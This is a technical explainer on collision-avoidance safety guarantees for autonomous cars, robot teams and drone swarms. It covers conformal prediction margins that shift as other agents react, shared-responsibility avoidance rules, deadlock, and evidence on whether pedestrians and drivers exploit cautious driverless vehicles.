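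The resulting guarantee applies to each round separately. With 95% confidence over the draw of the calibration sample, the other agents stay within the new radius in at least 90% of encounters. If the planner finds a plan that respects this radius, the encounter is also safe at that rate. Over 20 rounds with independent samples, the chance that the 90% rate holds in every round could be as low as 36%.

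The methods differ most in what they guarantee while the margins are still changing. Calibrating once gives no guarantee after the other agents react, and Binny and Dixit's procedure gives none until it has converged. The adaptive methods that adjust the radius after each miss guarantee only the long-run average miss rate. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' method guarantees coverage for each new policy before it is deployed, but only if its limit on the other agents' reactions is correct.

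### A simulated pedestrian and five drones

They first tested the method on a car and a pedestrian. The pedestrian walked at 0.5 m/s and moved away from the car, faster as it came closer. The forecaster did not account for this reaction and predicted that the pedestrian would walk in a straight line. Each round consisted of 1,000 five-second encounters, and the target coverage was 90%.

With the added term, the radius shrank from its large starting value to about 0.78 m, and coverage stayed at the target throughout. Without it, the car relied on the small errors measured while it had kept its distance. It then passed much closer to the pedestrian, who moved away from the forecast path, and coverage fell to nearly zero before recovering in later rounds. Two methods that never updated their measurements ended up with radii of about 0.54 m. Their coverage also fell to nearly zero, although the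 car's trips scored better on the planner's own measure.

The pedestrian in the experiment left the circle by moving away from the car, so being outside it did not necessarily mean being in danger. A pedestrian who steps forward because the car has slowed down would leave the circle on the side nearest the car. The experiment shows that old margins can become worthless, but its pedestrian reacts in the less dangerous way.

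In the drone simulation, a barrier-function filter kept one drone away from the forecast paths of five others. The filter's radius fell from 8 m to 3.82 m after one round and to about 1 m after five. The formula would have given 1.36 m after five rounds if the measured radius had stayed at 1.31 m, so the other drones must have stayed closer to their forecasts as the filter's radius shrank. Coverage remained above 90%, and the drone made more progress toward its goal than with any of the three comparison methods.

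None of the four methods had a collision. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other drones had trained together with agents that also avoided collisions, so their behavior changed little when the ego drone's policy did. The drone test therefore supports the claim that the radius can shrink without losing coverage, but it hardly tests the protection against a strong reaction.

### How strong a reaction the theory allows

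The safety guarantee and the proof of convergence have different requirements. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the radius converges if κ is below 1/3. Apart from sampling error, their bound on the distance to the final radius changes by a factor of 2κ/(1 − κ) in each round, which is less than 1 only when κ is below 1/3. For the drones, κ is 0.6 and the factor is 3, so the bound triples in each round and cannot show whether the radius converges. The radius did settle in the simulation.

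The proof also contains a milder bound that helps explain it. As long as the radius only shrinks, the factor is 2κ/(1 + κ), or 0.75 for the drones. If κ is below 1 and measurements are exact, a radius that starts above its final value would never have to grow. But real samples vary, and one unusually large measurement could force the radius to grow, and then the factor of 3 applies.

Both results assume that engineers know κ. They can calculate β from limits on how sensitively each agent responds at each time step, but these limits multiply over the encounter. With the pedestrian simulation's settings, and assuming the car and pedestrian stay at least 0.8 m apart, the formula allows a shift of about 190 m for every 1 m/s of change in the car's velocity, although the simulated pedestrian could walk only about 7.5 m in the 5 seconds.

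Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the limits from data, by trying a range of radii and measuring how strongly the actions and the other agents' paths respond. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real road, engineers would have to test how people react to small radii before knowing that those radii are safe.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the method to teams of cooperating robots and guarantees coverage after every update without requiring the margins to converge. In a simulation where ground robots and drones kept formation around obstacles, κ was between 9 and 11. At κ = 9.4, the formula for a single shrinking radius closes less than a tenth of the gap to the measured value in each round, so caution about strong reactions slows progress. Without the term for the shift, coverage in the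 simulation fell below the 90% target and more robots hit obstacles.

More data can't always make up for a strong reaction. Mahrous and Di Pietro use a number L to measure how much the whole distribution of outcomes changes when the predictor changes. If L is 1 or more, then for any procedure there is some environment where its prediction sets at the stable point either miss too often or contain every outcome. If L is below 1, the amount of data needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 at L = 0.5 and 100 at L = 0.9. L and κ measure different things, so these thresholds do not transfer directly to a car. A particular crowd may also be easier to predict than the worst case in the proof.

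### People who switch from waiting to going

All these conditions require that small causes have small effects. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) identifies this requirement as the main difference between performative prediction and models that start from what people want. A pedestrian who wants to cross either waits or goes, so a small change in the car's speed can have a large effect. If the pedestrian goes as soon as the car drops below 5 m/s, slowing from 5.1 to 4.9 m/s can change their position 1.5 seconds later by up to 3 m.

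This breaks the method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues unless β is very large, because their limit has to hold for each individual. Binny and Dixit's condition can tolerate some switching because it applies to the whole distribution of trajectories. In Mahrous and Di Pietro's bank example, each applicant either gets a loan or does not, but a small change in the threshold affects only the few applicants close to it. Similarly, if pedestrians' switching speeds are spread evenly between 2 and 7 m/s, slowing by 0.5 m/s within that range changes the decisions of only 10% of them, but if they all switch at 5 m/s, the same slowdown can change every decision.

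But even a gradual change in the population can make the margin jump, because the margin depends on one ranked error. Suppose 90 of 99 recorded people stay where they are and 9 step 1.4 m toward the road. For 90% coverage, the radius is the 90th smallest error, which is zero. If one more person steps out, the radius becomes 1.4 m. The average movement has changed by 1.4 cm, so L_CP is about 99. Binny and Dixit expect it to be at most 1 under mild assumptions, which evidently exclude a crowd where some people wait and others go. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues likewise assume, when they estimate the effect of sampling error on convergence, that the errors have no gap like the one between 0 and 1.4 m near the percentile they use.

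The ego agent can switch abruptly too. Binny and Dixit justify their assumption about the planner for constraints that vary smoothly, "without abrupt switching," but the car in the running example brakes fully if the radius is 1.01 m and keeps its speed if it is 0.99 m. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a limit on the planner's response for convex problems, in which any mixture of two permitted plans is also permitted. Steering around a person is not convex, because the car can pass on the left or the right but cannot take the average of the two paths. Near the point where the best side changes, a tiny change in the radius can switch the path from one side to the other.

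### Where the first radius comes from

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also require the first radius to be valid under the policy it leads to, and suggest choosing one large enough for any policy the ego agent might follow. Cherenson and Panagou's robots fall back on their first margins whenever no new margins satisfy the conditions. This helps only if the first margins are valid in every round and still let the robots do their work.

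For the pedestrian beside the road, the control bound of 2 m/s gives such a radius, 3 m. The car then brakes for everyone in the first round. If people stay put anyway, the measured radius may be 0.6 m. With κ = 0.3, the new radius is (0.6 + 0.3 × 3) / 1.3 = 1.15 m, so the car still brakes. If the next measurement is also 0.6 m, the radius falls to 0.73 m and the car starts to drive past.

If people instead cross because the car brakes, the measured radius stays at 1.4 m. The formula never goes below the measured value, so the car keeps braking, and the engineers never collect data on how people respond to a car that doesn't brake. They would have to get that data elsewhere, such as from recordings of human drivers or trials on a closed track. Even then, the result would hold only while people keep responding to the car as they did in the trials.

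## Robot teams and drone swarms

Engineers can program every robot in a warehouse or every drone in a swarm, which they cannot do with pedestrians. If all the robots' safety filters use the same avoidance rule, no robot has to predict whether a teammate will give way, because the rule sets how much each one must yield. The safety guarantee then depends on every robot following the rule.

### Half of the avoiding each

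Suppose two robots drive straight toward each other, and each robot's safety filter predicts that the other robot will hold its velocity. Each robot swerves far enough to avoid the collision even if the other does not swerve. One cycle later, each robot is out of the other's way, so the filters let both return to their original courses. This puts the robots back on a collision course, and the swerving repeats.

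In the method of van den Berg, Lin and Manocha (2008), in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*, each robot makes only half of the correction:

> v_new = ½ · v_current + ½ · v_alone

Here v_alone is a velocity that would avoid the collision even if the other robot did not react. If one robot alone would need a sideways speed of 0.4 m/s, each moves sideways at 0.2 m/s, in opposite directions. Together, these movements avoid the collision if both robots pass on the same side, for example by keeping right. They choose the same side without communicating if each picks the permitted velocity closest to its current one. When they approach exactly head-on, moving left or right requires the same change in velocity, so they also need a tie-breaking rule.

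In one simulation, robots on a circle swapped places with those on the opposite side. For 1,000 robots, the software computed more than ten steps per second, each covering a quarter of a second of simulated time, so it ran faster than real time. In a dense crowd, the rule may forbid every velocity a robot can reach. The software then weighs the time left before a collision against the deviation from the preferred velocity, and the proof no longer applies. ORCA, one of the methods in the crowd tests, keeps the same convention. *Independent Navigation of Multiple Robots and Virtual Agents* (Snape, Guy and colleagues, 2010) demonstrates it for teams.

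### Splitting a pair's constraint

A heavy robot can't change its velocity instantly, so its filter also has to allow for braking. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, use control barrier functions for this. They define a pair of robots as safe if

> closing speed ≤ √( 2 · (a₁ + a₂) · (d − D) )

where d is the distance between the robots, D is the safety distance, and a₁ and a₂ are the highest accelerations the two robots can manage. At this closing speed, they can just stop approaching each other in time if both brake as hard as possible. A barrier function constraint keeps the pair within the limit, and the method divides this constraint in proportion to a₁ and a₂, because a more agile robot can do more of the avoiding.

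Each robot solves its own small problem and considers only nearby robots. With 100 simulated robots, this took about 8 milliseconds per cycle, compared with 238 when a central computer solved the problem for the whole team. However, the filters intervene earlier, so the team takes longer to finish. Wang and colleagues also tested the method on wheeled robots with task policies designed to cause collisions, and all the robots reached their goals without colliding. Wang, Egerstedt and Ames (2017) extended the certificates to teams of quadrotors. *Safety barrier certificates for heterogeneous multi-robot systems* extends them to mixed teams, in which each robot estimates what it needs to know about its neighbors' dynamics.

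A simpler version shows how the split works. Lyu, Luo and Dolan (2022), in *Responsibility-associated Multi-agent Collision Avoidance with Social Preferences*, start with robots that can change velocity instantly. For robots at positions x₁ and x₂ with velocities u₁ and u₂, the constraint is

> −2(x₁ − x₂)·u₁ + 2(x₁ − x₂)·u₂ ≤ γ · (d² − D²)

The constant γ sets how quickly the robots may approach the safety distance. The first term depends only on robot 1's velocity and the second only on robot 2's, so each robot can keep its own term below a share of the right-hand side without knowing the other's velocity. If the shares add up to 1, the pair satisfies the whole constraint.

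In a head-on approach, the constraint becomes a limit on the sum of the two speeds:

> speed 1 + speed 2 ≤ γ · (d² − D²) / (2d)

Suppose D is 1 m, measured between the robots' centers, γ is 1 per second, and both task policies propose driving forward at 1 m/s. A negative limit means that robot 1 has to back away:

| Distance | Limit on the sum of the speeds | Robot 1's limit if it takes half | Robot 1's limit if robot 2 keeps driving at 1 m/s |
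|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 2.40 m/s | 1.20 m/s | 1.40 m/s |
| 3 m | 1.33 m/s | 0.67 m/s | 0.33 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.75 m/s | 0.38 m/s | −0.25 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | −1.00 m/s |

If both robots do half of the collision avoidance, they start to slow down when they are about 4.2 m apart and never come closer than 1 m. If robot 1 does its half and robot 2 does nothing, they are already approaching each other too fast when they are 3 m apart, at 1.67 m/s instead of 1.33 m/s. At 1 m, robot 1 is standing still while robot 2 keeps coming at full speed. Robot 1 then backs away, but too slowly. If the robots are 0.8 m wide, they collide at about 0.9 m/s.

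To stay safe on its own, robot 1 would have to obey the limits in the last column. It would start backing away at 2.4 m and match robot 2's speed by the time they were 1 m apart. It would also need to know robot 2's velocity and have free space behind it.

### Selfish and cooperative robots

The shares don't have to be equal. Van den Berg and colleagues allow any split that adds up to the whole correction, so that some robots can have priority over others. Lyu and colleagues calculate the split from a score θ for each robot, which is higher the more cooperative the robot should be:

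> φ₁ = 90° · θ₁ / (θ₁ + θ₂) and ω₁ = cos²(φ₁)

The share ω₁ is the part of the permitted approach that robot 1 may use, so a robot with a larger share has to avoid the other less. The angles of the two robots add up to 90°, so their shares add up to 1. If θ is 1 for a selfish robot and 3 for a cooperative one, their shares are 85% and 15%. At 3 m in the head-on example, the selfish robot may drive at up to 1.14 m/s and the cooperative one at up to 0.20 m/s. Two equally selfish robots get half each, because the shares depend only on the ratio of their scores.

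The method borrows the idea from social value orientation, a psychological measure of how people weigh their own rewards against those of others. An engineer assigns the scores, and each robot has to know its neighbors' scores because it does not infer them. *Safe Interactive Autonomy for Multi-Agent Systems* (Lyu, 2023) describes later work that sets the shares according to the estimated risk in a crowded scene, so that the whole team is less likely to violate its safety limits.

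### Safe pairs in an unsafe group

A robot between two others may be able to avoid either one but not both. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with simulated air taxis. One flies at 110 knots toward two others, about 1.3 km ahead and slightly to either side. When only one of the others is present, their filters keep the two aircraft apart and both reach their goals. With all three present, they come closer than the safety distance, even though every pair starts inside its own safe set and every aircraft tries to avoid the others.

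Control theorists call such a starting position a leaky corner if it lies in the safe set of every pair but outside the safe set of the group. An exact calculation would have to treat all three aircraft as one system, which has more state variables than a grid can easily handle.

Wang and colleagues' most cautious filter keeps enough distance for every robot to brake to a standstill. If a robot finds no action that satisfies all its constraints, it brakes as hard as it can and waits. This makes the team safe at any size, but the filter intervenes more than the ordinary version. In a simulated encounter between two robots, it was active for 5.4 seconds, compared with 4.5 for the ordinary version. An air taxi flying on its wings can't use this method because it has to keep moving at 30 m/s or more.

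Choi and colleagues instead try to keep each aircraft from having to avoid two others at once. They calculate a conflict range, beyond which an aircraft could avoid another one even if the other did its worst. Suppose only one neighbor is inside this range. The aircraft and that neighbor can then cooperate, while each of the others can stay clear of the aircraft whatever it does. Three layers of software put this into practice:

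- A task policy, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, loses points when more than one neighbor is inside the conflict range and approaching.
- A prioritization step picks the neighbor with the smallest safety margin.
- A filter corrects the action to avoid that neighbor, assuming that it cooperates.

When constraints conflict, the filter therefore addresses only the most urgent one and relies on the task policy to make such conflicts rare. It also does its calculation for one aircraft at a time, so the maneuvers of neighboring aircraft may still interfere with one another. Choi and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only pairs of aircraft.

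In simulations with four drones, this method had no near-collisions, and two competing methods had almost none. With eight drones crossing between two lines, the competing methods had drones too close together in about 9% of the recorded data, while the layered method still had no near-collisions. The simulated air taxis were harder to keep apart. Choi and colleagues compared three ways of training the task policy, with 25 runs of each:

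| Training | Eight aircraft merging: travel time | Too close | Sixteen aircraft crossing: travel time | Too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
| With the filter | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| With the filter and the conflict penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

"Too close" is the share of the recorded data in which aircraft violated the required separation of about 460 m, so these cases were not necessarily collisions. The full method saved a lot of time in both scenarios, but it never eliminated the violations, and in the crossing scenario it was hardly safer than training without the filter.

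The team also flew three small Crazyflie drones through two shared waypoints. The drones finished in 13 seconds with the layered method and 25 seconds with a task policy trained without the filter. They took longer with the second policy because the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint the others were using, and that drone had to come back. A motion-capture system supplied the positions and one laptop ran all three policies, so the flights did not test the drones' own sensors or radios.

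### Deadlock

When both robots in the head-on example take half, they slow down until they are 1 m apart and then stop. They are safe, but neither reaches its goal. Each filter would allow its robot to move sideways, but the goals lie straight ahead, so each task policy outputs a velocity straight ahead, and the closest velocity the filter permits is zero.

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems*, describe deadlock as a balance of forces in which the task policy pulls each robot toward its goal and the constraint pushes it away from the other robot just as hard. They prove that two robots in deadlock are exactly at the safety distance, and that deadlocks exist whenever the robots and their goals can lie on one line with these forces balanced.

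For two robots, these deadlocked states make up a vanishingly small part of all possible states, so a random nudge can free the robots, but they could deadlock again. Larger teams can get stuck in many more ways. Grover and colleagues count 1 possible blocking pattern for two robots, 4 for three and 18 for four. Their lower bound for N robots, ½(N + 1)(N − 1)!, gives about 2 million for ten.

Unequal shares alone do not solve the head-on case. The selfish robot arrives faster, but at 1 m both limits are still zero. Lyu and colleagues therefore add a right-hand rule, under which robots that are about to block each other move to the right. Wang and colleagues similarly detect deadlocks and push the robots in a consistent direction, as a traffic rule would. Such rules make the robots take a detour and work only if every robot uses the same one.

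In a simulation by Lyu and colleagues, six robots on a circle had to swap places with the robots opposite them. When they had equal shares of responsibility for avoiding collisions, they met in the middle, formed a ring and rotated slowly until they could separate, which took 250 of the 620 time steps. When each pair consisted of a selfish and a cooperative robot, the cooperative ones formed an outer ring, and the robots separated after 133 steps and finished after 415. But the cooperative robots traveled twice as far as the selfish ones during the deadlock. Unequal shares also helped two simulated cars at a highway ramp. The cars blocked each other at the merging point when they were equally selfish, but when one was more selfish, it went first.

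Grover and colleagues designed a controller that provably leads robots out of deadlock and on to their goals, and tested it on small wheeled robots. But their detailed analysis covers only two and three robots, and it is hard to extend to a swarm because there are so many possible patterns.

### Plans that arrive late

A robot can measure a teammate's position and velocity, but not where the teammate will turn next. Teammates can broadcast their planned paths so that each robot's filter can treat the others as obstacles with known motion. This works as long as every robot has every other robot's current plan.

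If a drone that can accelerate at 5 m/s² changes its plan, it can be 10 cm from where the old plan put it after 0.2 seconds. If its teammates still haven't received the new plan after a full second, it can be 2.5 m away from where they expect it. A fixed margin can cover a short delay, but the margin needed grows with the square of the delay, so a fixed margin soon becomes impractical when messages are lost.

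Delay can also cause a collision, even when every message arrives. If two drones change their plans at the same moment, each checks its new plan against the other's old one. Both checks can succeed even though the new plans cross. The drones can avoid this by taking turns changing plans and following their last announced plan until the others have confirmed the new one. If every plan ends in a safe hover, a drone that loses contact can finish its plan and hover at the end. This is safe if the others keep that place free, but one bad radio link can then hold up the whole team. Choi and colleagues did not analyze how a limited communication range would affect their drones, which share positions, speeds and goals with their neighbors.

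### Inferring what a teammate knows

A robot can sometimes infer what another robot knows without receiving a message. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers two robots that carry a piece of furniture together when only one of them knows about an obstacle. That robot's safety filter changes its action to avoid the obstacle, and the other robot infers the obstacle's location from the change.

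For a round obstacle, the change in the action reveals the direction, because the filter pushes the robot directly away from the center. The distance follows from the filter's own rule. Whenever the filter has to intervene, it lets the safety margin shrink by exactly a fraction γ in one step:

> (θ − s_next)² − r² = (1 − γ) · [ (θ − s)² − r² ]

Here s and s_next are the robot's positions before and after the step, θ is the center of the obstacle, and r is the distance to keep from it. Suppose r is 1 m and γ is 0.2. The robot's planner proposed moving forward 0.5 m, but the robot moved only 0.28 m. Solving the equation with s = 0 and s_next = 0.28 gives θ = 3, so the obstacle's center is 3 m ahead of where the robot started. (The equation has another solution, behind the robot, but the direction of the change rules it out.)

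The observer has to know the action that the planner originally proposed, as well as r, γ and the shape of the obstacle. The robots therefore don't need to send a message about the obstacle, but they have to agree on a great deal beforehand. The method also needs a filter that intervenes early. Nguyen and colleagues compared their filter with one that acted only when the next step would enter the obstacle's safety zone. By then, the uninformed robot had often already collided. In 100 simulated runs with each filter, the robots averaged 0.1 collisions per run and discovered 90% of the obstacles with the early filter, compared with 5.6 collisions and 19% with the late one.

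Inferring an obstacle's position from a teammate's movement is harder when the teammate may have moved for another reason, such as maintaining its distance from the other robots in the formation. The equations then have more unknowns than they can determine, so the software searches for a solution near its initial guess. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this search converges, but not that it converges to the obstacle's true position. In their tests, it found the right position from most starting guesses.

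The robots take turns so that the cause of each movement is clear. One robot at a time acts on what it alone knows, while the others act only on what the whole team knows. The robot whose turn it is keeps the others safe by staying an extra distance from obstacles, equal to the largest distance the formation allows between robots. For example, if robots must stay at least 0.5 m from an obstacle's center and within 1.2 m of each other, that robot stays at least 1.7 m from the center. The guarantee starts only after every robot has had a turn, and the extra distance can prevent the team from using narrow passages.

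Nguyen and colleagues also tested the method on two four-legged robots connected by a rope. The rear robot knew about an obstacle in one test and a gap between two walls in another, and the front robot inferred each in time to get past. The front robot had direct access to the rear robot's filtered actions, so it remains to be shown how well the method works when a robot has to estimate those actions with its own sensors.

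### An outsider in the swarm

Birds, hobby drones and people with carts don't follow any of these conventions. If a robot leaves half of the avoiding to one of them, nobody does that half, as in the head-on example. With reciprocal velocity obstacles, the robot makes half of the remaining correction in each cycle, so it reaches 50%, then 75%, then 87.5% of the swerve it needs. The swerve it needs also grows as the distance shrinks.

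Van den Berg and colleagues have their robots do all the avoiding when the other agent does not react. In their simulation, eleven agents crossed a street with a moving car, and those that couldn't get across in time waited for it to pass. Choi and colleagues describe a version of their filter that assumes worst-case behavior from a neighbor that does not cooperate. Nguyen and colleagues treat other teams as obstacles that may move in any direction up to a top speed, and enlarge the safety distance by the farthest an obstacle could move in one step.

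These substitutes bring back the control bounds and forecasts that the convention was meant to replace, and they require more space between agents. Suppose two robots can each brake at 1 m/s² and have 2 m to spare beyond the safety distance. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, teammates may close at up to 2.8 m/s because both will brake. If the other agent is an outsider that holds its velocity, the limit is 2 m/s. If the outsider might accelerate toward the robot at 1 m/s² indefinitely, no closing speed is safe, because the robot can only match that acceleration and so can't reduce the closing speed.

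An agent outside the team can also endanger robots that never encounter it. A robot that dodges a bird may move into the path of a teammate whose filter assumes it will do half of the work of avoiding a collision. If the robots infer obstacles from each other's movements, they could also wrongly infer a fixed obstacle from the dodge.

Finally, each robot has to recognize outsiders. It could assume worst-case behavior from any agent that doesn't identify itself as a teammate, as a cautious car does with pedestrians who might not make room. But a teammate whose filter has failed may still identify itself correctly, and the others will keep relying on it to do half of the collision avoidance.

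## When the other agents are learning

Robots in a team can share the work of avoiding collisions only while every robot follows the agreed rule. A robot whose controller is still training may change its rule, and pedestrians and drivers also change their behavior with experience. Past observations of an agent may then no longer describe how it behaves when the filter has to act. How much this weakens a safety guarantee depends on when the learning happens.

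### Four kinds of learner

Suppose a driverless car often meets another company's delivery robots. If the company trained the robots' controller and then froze it, the controller is a fixed policy. Conformal prediction works even if engineers don't understand the neural network inside the controller, because it only requires that the next robot behave like the recorded ones. The margin stays valid as long as the car's own driving doesn't change either.

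If the company updates the controller once a month, each update invalidates the margin. If computing a new one takes 199 recordings, as in the earlier example of a 20-step path, the car has no valid margin for the first 199 encounters after an update, unless the engineers can put an upper bound on how far the behavior has shifted.

A robot may also adapt during an encounter, for example by edging forward to see whether the car brakes. If it starts every encounter afresh and always learns in the same way, its policy is still fixed, though it has a memory. A margin calculated from recordings of whole encounters still holds for such a robot. The margin fails if the robot uses what it learned in one encounter in the next.

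When several agents learn at once, each one changes the conditions under which the others learn. Their behavior may never settle into a fixed pattern that engineers can record.

| The other agent | Worst-case physical bound | Margin from past forecast errors |
|---|---|---|
| Learned its policy, which is now frozen | Holds | Holds if the recordings show this policy |
| Updates its policy between encounters | Holds | Expires with each update |
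| Adapts during an encounter | Holds | Holds only for whole encounters that all start afresh |
| Learns while others are learning too | Holds | Fails, because the behavior keeps changing |

The worst-case bound still holds in every row because learning does not make a robot's motors stronger, but this applies only when the bound rests on a physical limit. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety assumes that a pedestrian beside the road will notice the car and stop within 50 cm. That is a habit rather than a physical limit, and people can abandon it once it no longer benefits them.

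Adaptive conformal prediction's guarantee also holds against any learner, but it covers only the long-run fraction of predictions that miss. An opponent that figures out when the margin is smallest could cause all of the misses at those moments, when they are most dangerous.

### The crossing game

Even a guarantee that never fails can change how others behave. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, describes crossing the street as a game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A pedestrian and a car both want to go first, and both would rather wait than collide:

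| | Car keeps going | Car stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian steps out** | Collision | Pedestrian saves time, car loses time |
| **Pedestrian waits** | Car saves time, pedestrian loses time | Both lose time |

Suppose the pedestrian loses 10 seconds by waiting and considers being hit as bad as losing 10 million seconds, or about four months. Stepping out is worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in a million. If one human driver in 10,000 is too drunk or distracted to stop, the pedestrian would lose the equivalent of 1,000 seconds on average by stepping out, so they wait. If the car always stops, stepping out saves 10 seconds, so the pedestrian has no reason to wait.

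A safety filter creates this situation by removing the collision as a possible outcome. Millard-Ball points out that the pedestrian still has to leave the car enough room to brake. The car in the earlier examples needs 10 m to stop, so a pedestrian can safely step out 15 m ahead of it but not 5 m ahead.

People can learn by accident that a car will stop for them. A person who steps out by mistake and sees the car stop has saved 10 seconds, and may try it again. A robot that learns by trial and error could find the same shortcut. Millard-Ball thinks driverless cars might cut in front of one another because each can count on the other to brake. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, he compares riding in a driverless car to driving down a street full of unaccompanied five-year-olds.

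The argument depends on people being able to tell which cars are driverless. The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* notes that this may be difficult while most cars still have human drivers, so people may keep waiting until they are sure a car has seen them.

### Do people take advantage?

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for this behavior on real roads, using 25,906 recordings of about nine seconds each from Waymo's driverless cars. Software picked out every case in which a human driver changed lanes just ahead of the Waymo car or another human-driven car nearby, and measured the gap as the driver entered the lane.

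| Car behind the gap | Cut-ins | Median gap | Gap under 10 m | Gap under 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car | 706 | 7.58 m | 68.0% | 9.1% |
| Human-driven car | 3,172 | 9.57 m | 51.8% | 14.4% |

Drivers typically cut in about 2 m closer to the Waymo car, although the very shortest gaps were rarer. When the car behind was driving at 40 to 65 km/h, the typical gap was still shorter for the Waymo car (7.51 m, compared with 9.25 m).

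This fits the idea that drivers exploit the Waymo car's caution, but there are other explanations. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may have noticed that the car brakes reliably, which would make a shorter gap reasonable. They also acknowledge that the Waymo car keeps a longer distance from the car ahead, which may create room for these cut-ins. If so, their proposal to add at least 2 m to the car's safety buffer could lead to more cut-ins.

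Speed may also explain part of the difference. Drivers who cut in ahead of a Waymo car were typically 6.9 km/h faster than it, compared with 3.8 km/h when the car behind had a human driver. Alhuraish and colleagues take this as a sign that drivers expect the Waymo car to make room. But a faster car pulls away from the one behind it, so its driver needs a smaller gap, and the speed-matched comparison did not control for this speed difference. The reported distances are also inconsistent. By the paper's definitions, the smallest distance during the lane change cannot be larger than the gap at entry, but its median, 12.10 m, is larger than the median gap at entry.

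*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested the crossing game directly. Each of 27 people crossed 20 times in front of a small driverless vehicle that did not always yield. When a collision was possible, the vehicle chose randomly between full and half speed every half second, using probabilities from a game-theoretic model. The model keeps a small chance of not yielding at every step so that pedestrians have a reason to give way. A passenger could stop the vehicle at once by letting go of a handle. The participants knew this, and knew that such a stop would count as a failed crossing.

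The passenger had to make three emergency stops. All three participants involved said that they had deliberately tested the passenger and would have been less aggressive without this protection. The crossing game predicts this behavior from people who know that a vehicle will stop.

The other results provide less evidence about exploitation. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the contested encounters, but the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after each pedestrian win and farther away after each loss, which pushes the result toward an even split. Participants' choices best fit a model in which a collision is only as bad as a 3-second delay. Soni and Fox attribute this low figure partly to the safety measures, which limited the vehicle to 0.2 m/s and made people take such small steps that they walked about 3.5 times slower than usual. The experiment did not compare this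 vehicle with one that always yields, and the analysis pools all 20 crossings, so it does not show whether people became bolder with practice.

Other studies suggest that exploitation depends on the person. In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, aggressive drivers were more likely to take advantage of a defensive driverless car than of a human driver. Moderate drivers were no more likely to do so, but they felt more anxious and were more likely to behave aggressively when they met a driverless car. Defensive drivers showed none of these differences. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarizes a virtual reality experiment in Leeds in which pedestrians who believed that a car was driverless were less likely to cross in front of it. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* reports a survey in which pedestrians were also more cautious toward automated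 vehicles in all but one scenario. The exception may be because people expect such vehicles to follow traffic rules more strictly.

These findings are compatible if people are wary of driverless cars at first and become bolder as they learn that the cars stop. *Wait or cross?* also summarizes a survey of 589 people in China that gives this some support, because those who trusted driverless cars more were more willing to cross. But a survey taken at one time cannot show that people change with experience. To test that, researchers would have to follow the same people for months in a city where driverless cars are common.

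Designers could try to make exploitation less rewarding. In an online experiment, *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that people bullied a simulated driverless car out of its right of way. A policy that adapted to such behavior and punished it made repeat offenses much less common. The paper leaves open how punishment would work alongside a car's built-in safety features. A car whose filter prevents every avoidable collision cannot credibly threaten to hit anyone. It could be assertive in harmless ways, such as creeping forward while it can still stop, but people may learn to ignore that.

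### Training a filter against an opponent

Some learning agents may find situations in which the filter fails. Engineers can look for these situations before the learners do by training an opponent to cause failures while training the filter to prevent them. This method approximates the worst-case game between the ego agent and its opponent when the game has too many state variables to solve on a grid.

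*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trains three neural networks together. One controls the robot, one controls the opponent, and the third, the critic, estimates Q(x, u, d), the worst future safety margin if the robot takes action u in state x and the opponent takes action d. The robot's network learns to raise this margin, and the opponent's learns to lower it. The opponent's network learns faster so that it stays close to the best attack on the robot's current policy.

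An opponent that has trained against only one controller may miss attacks on others. The team therefore trains it further against controllers saved from many training runs. In operation, the filter then solves this problem in every cycle:

> minimize ‖u − u_task‖² subject to Q(x, u, d*(x, u)) ≥ β(V(x))

Here d* is the trained opponent's reply to u, V(x) is the safety margin in the current state, and β determines what fraction of that margin must remain after one step, for example 90%. The filter is a control barrier function filter that uses learned parts instead of formulas.

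The team tested the filter on a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. The opponent could push anywhere on the robot's body, in any direction, with up to 50 N of force. The robot stayed up in all 50 trials with this filter, in 38% of trials with a filter that switched to a fallback policy at the last moment, and in 16% without a filter.

The exact solution of the game would protect the robot against every push within the limit. The learned version has a much weaker guarantee. It covers only opponents whose policies are close to the trained opponent's, and only if the trained opponent has found the best attack among policies similar to its own. The test also favored the filter, because the opponent in the trials was the same network the filter used to predict attacks. Even against this opponent, 50 trials without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of about 6%, at 95% confidence.

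### Policies that are hard to exploit

A robot that never falls or crashes can still lose to an opponent that has found a weakness in how it plays. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, measure this weakness in games where one side's gain is the other's loss:

> exploitability = value of the game − result against the strongest possible opponent

The value of the game is the result a player can secure with perfect play. In a symmetric game it is zero, meaning wins and losses balance. A policy with zero exploitability achieves at least the value of the game against every opponent, so an opponent gains nothing by studying it.

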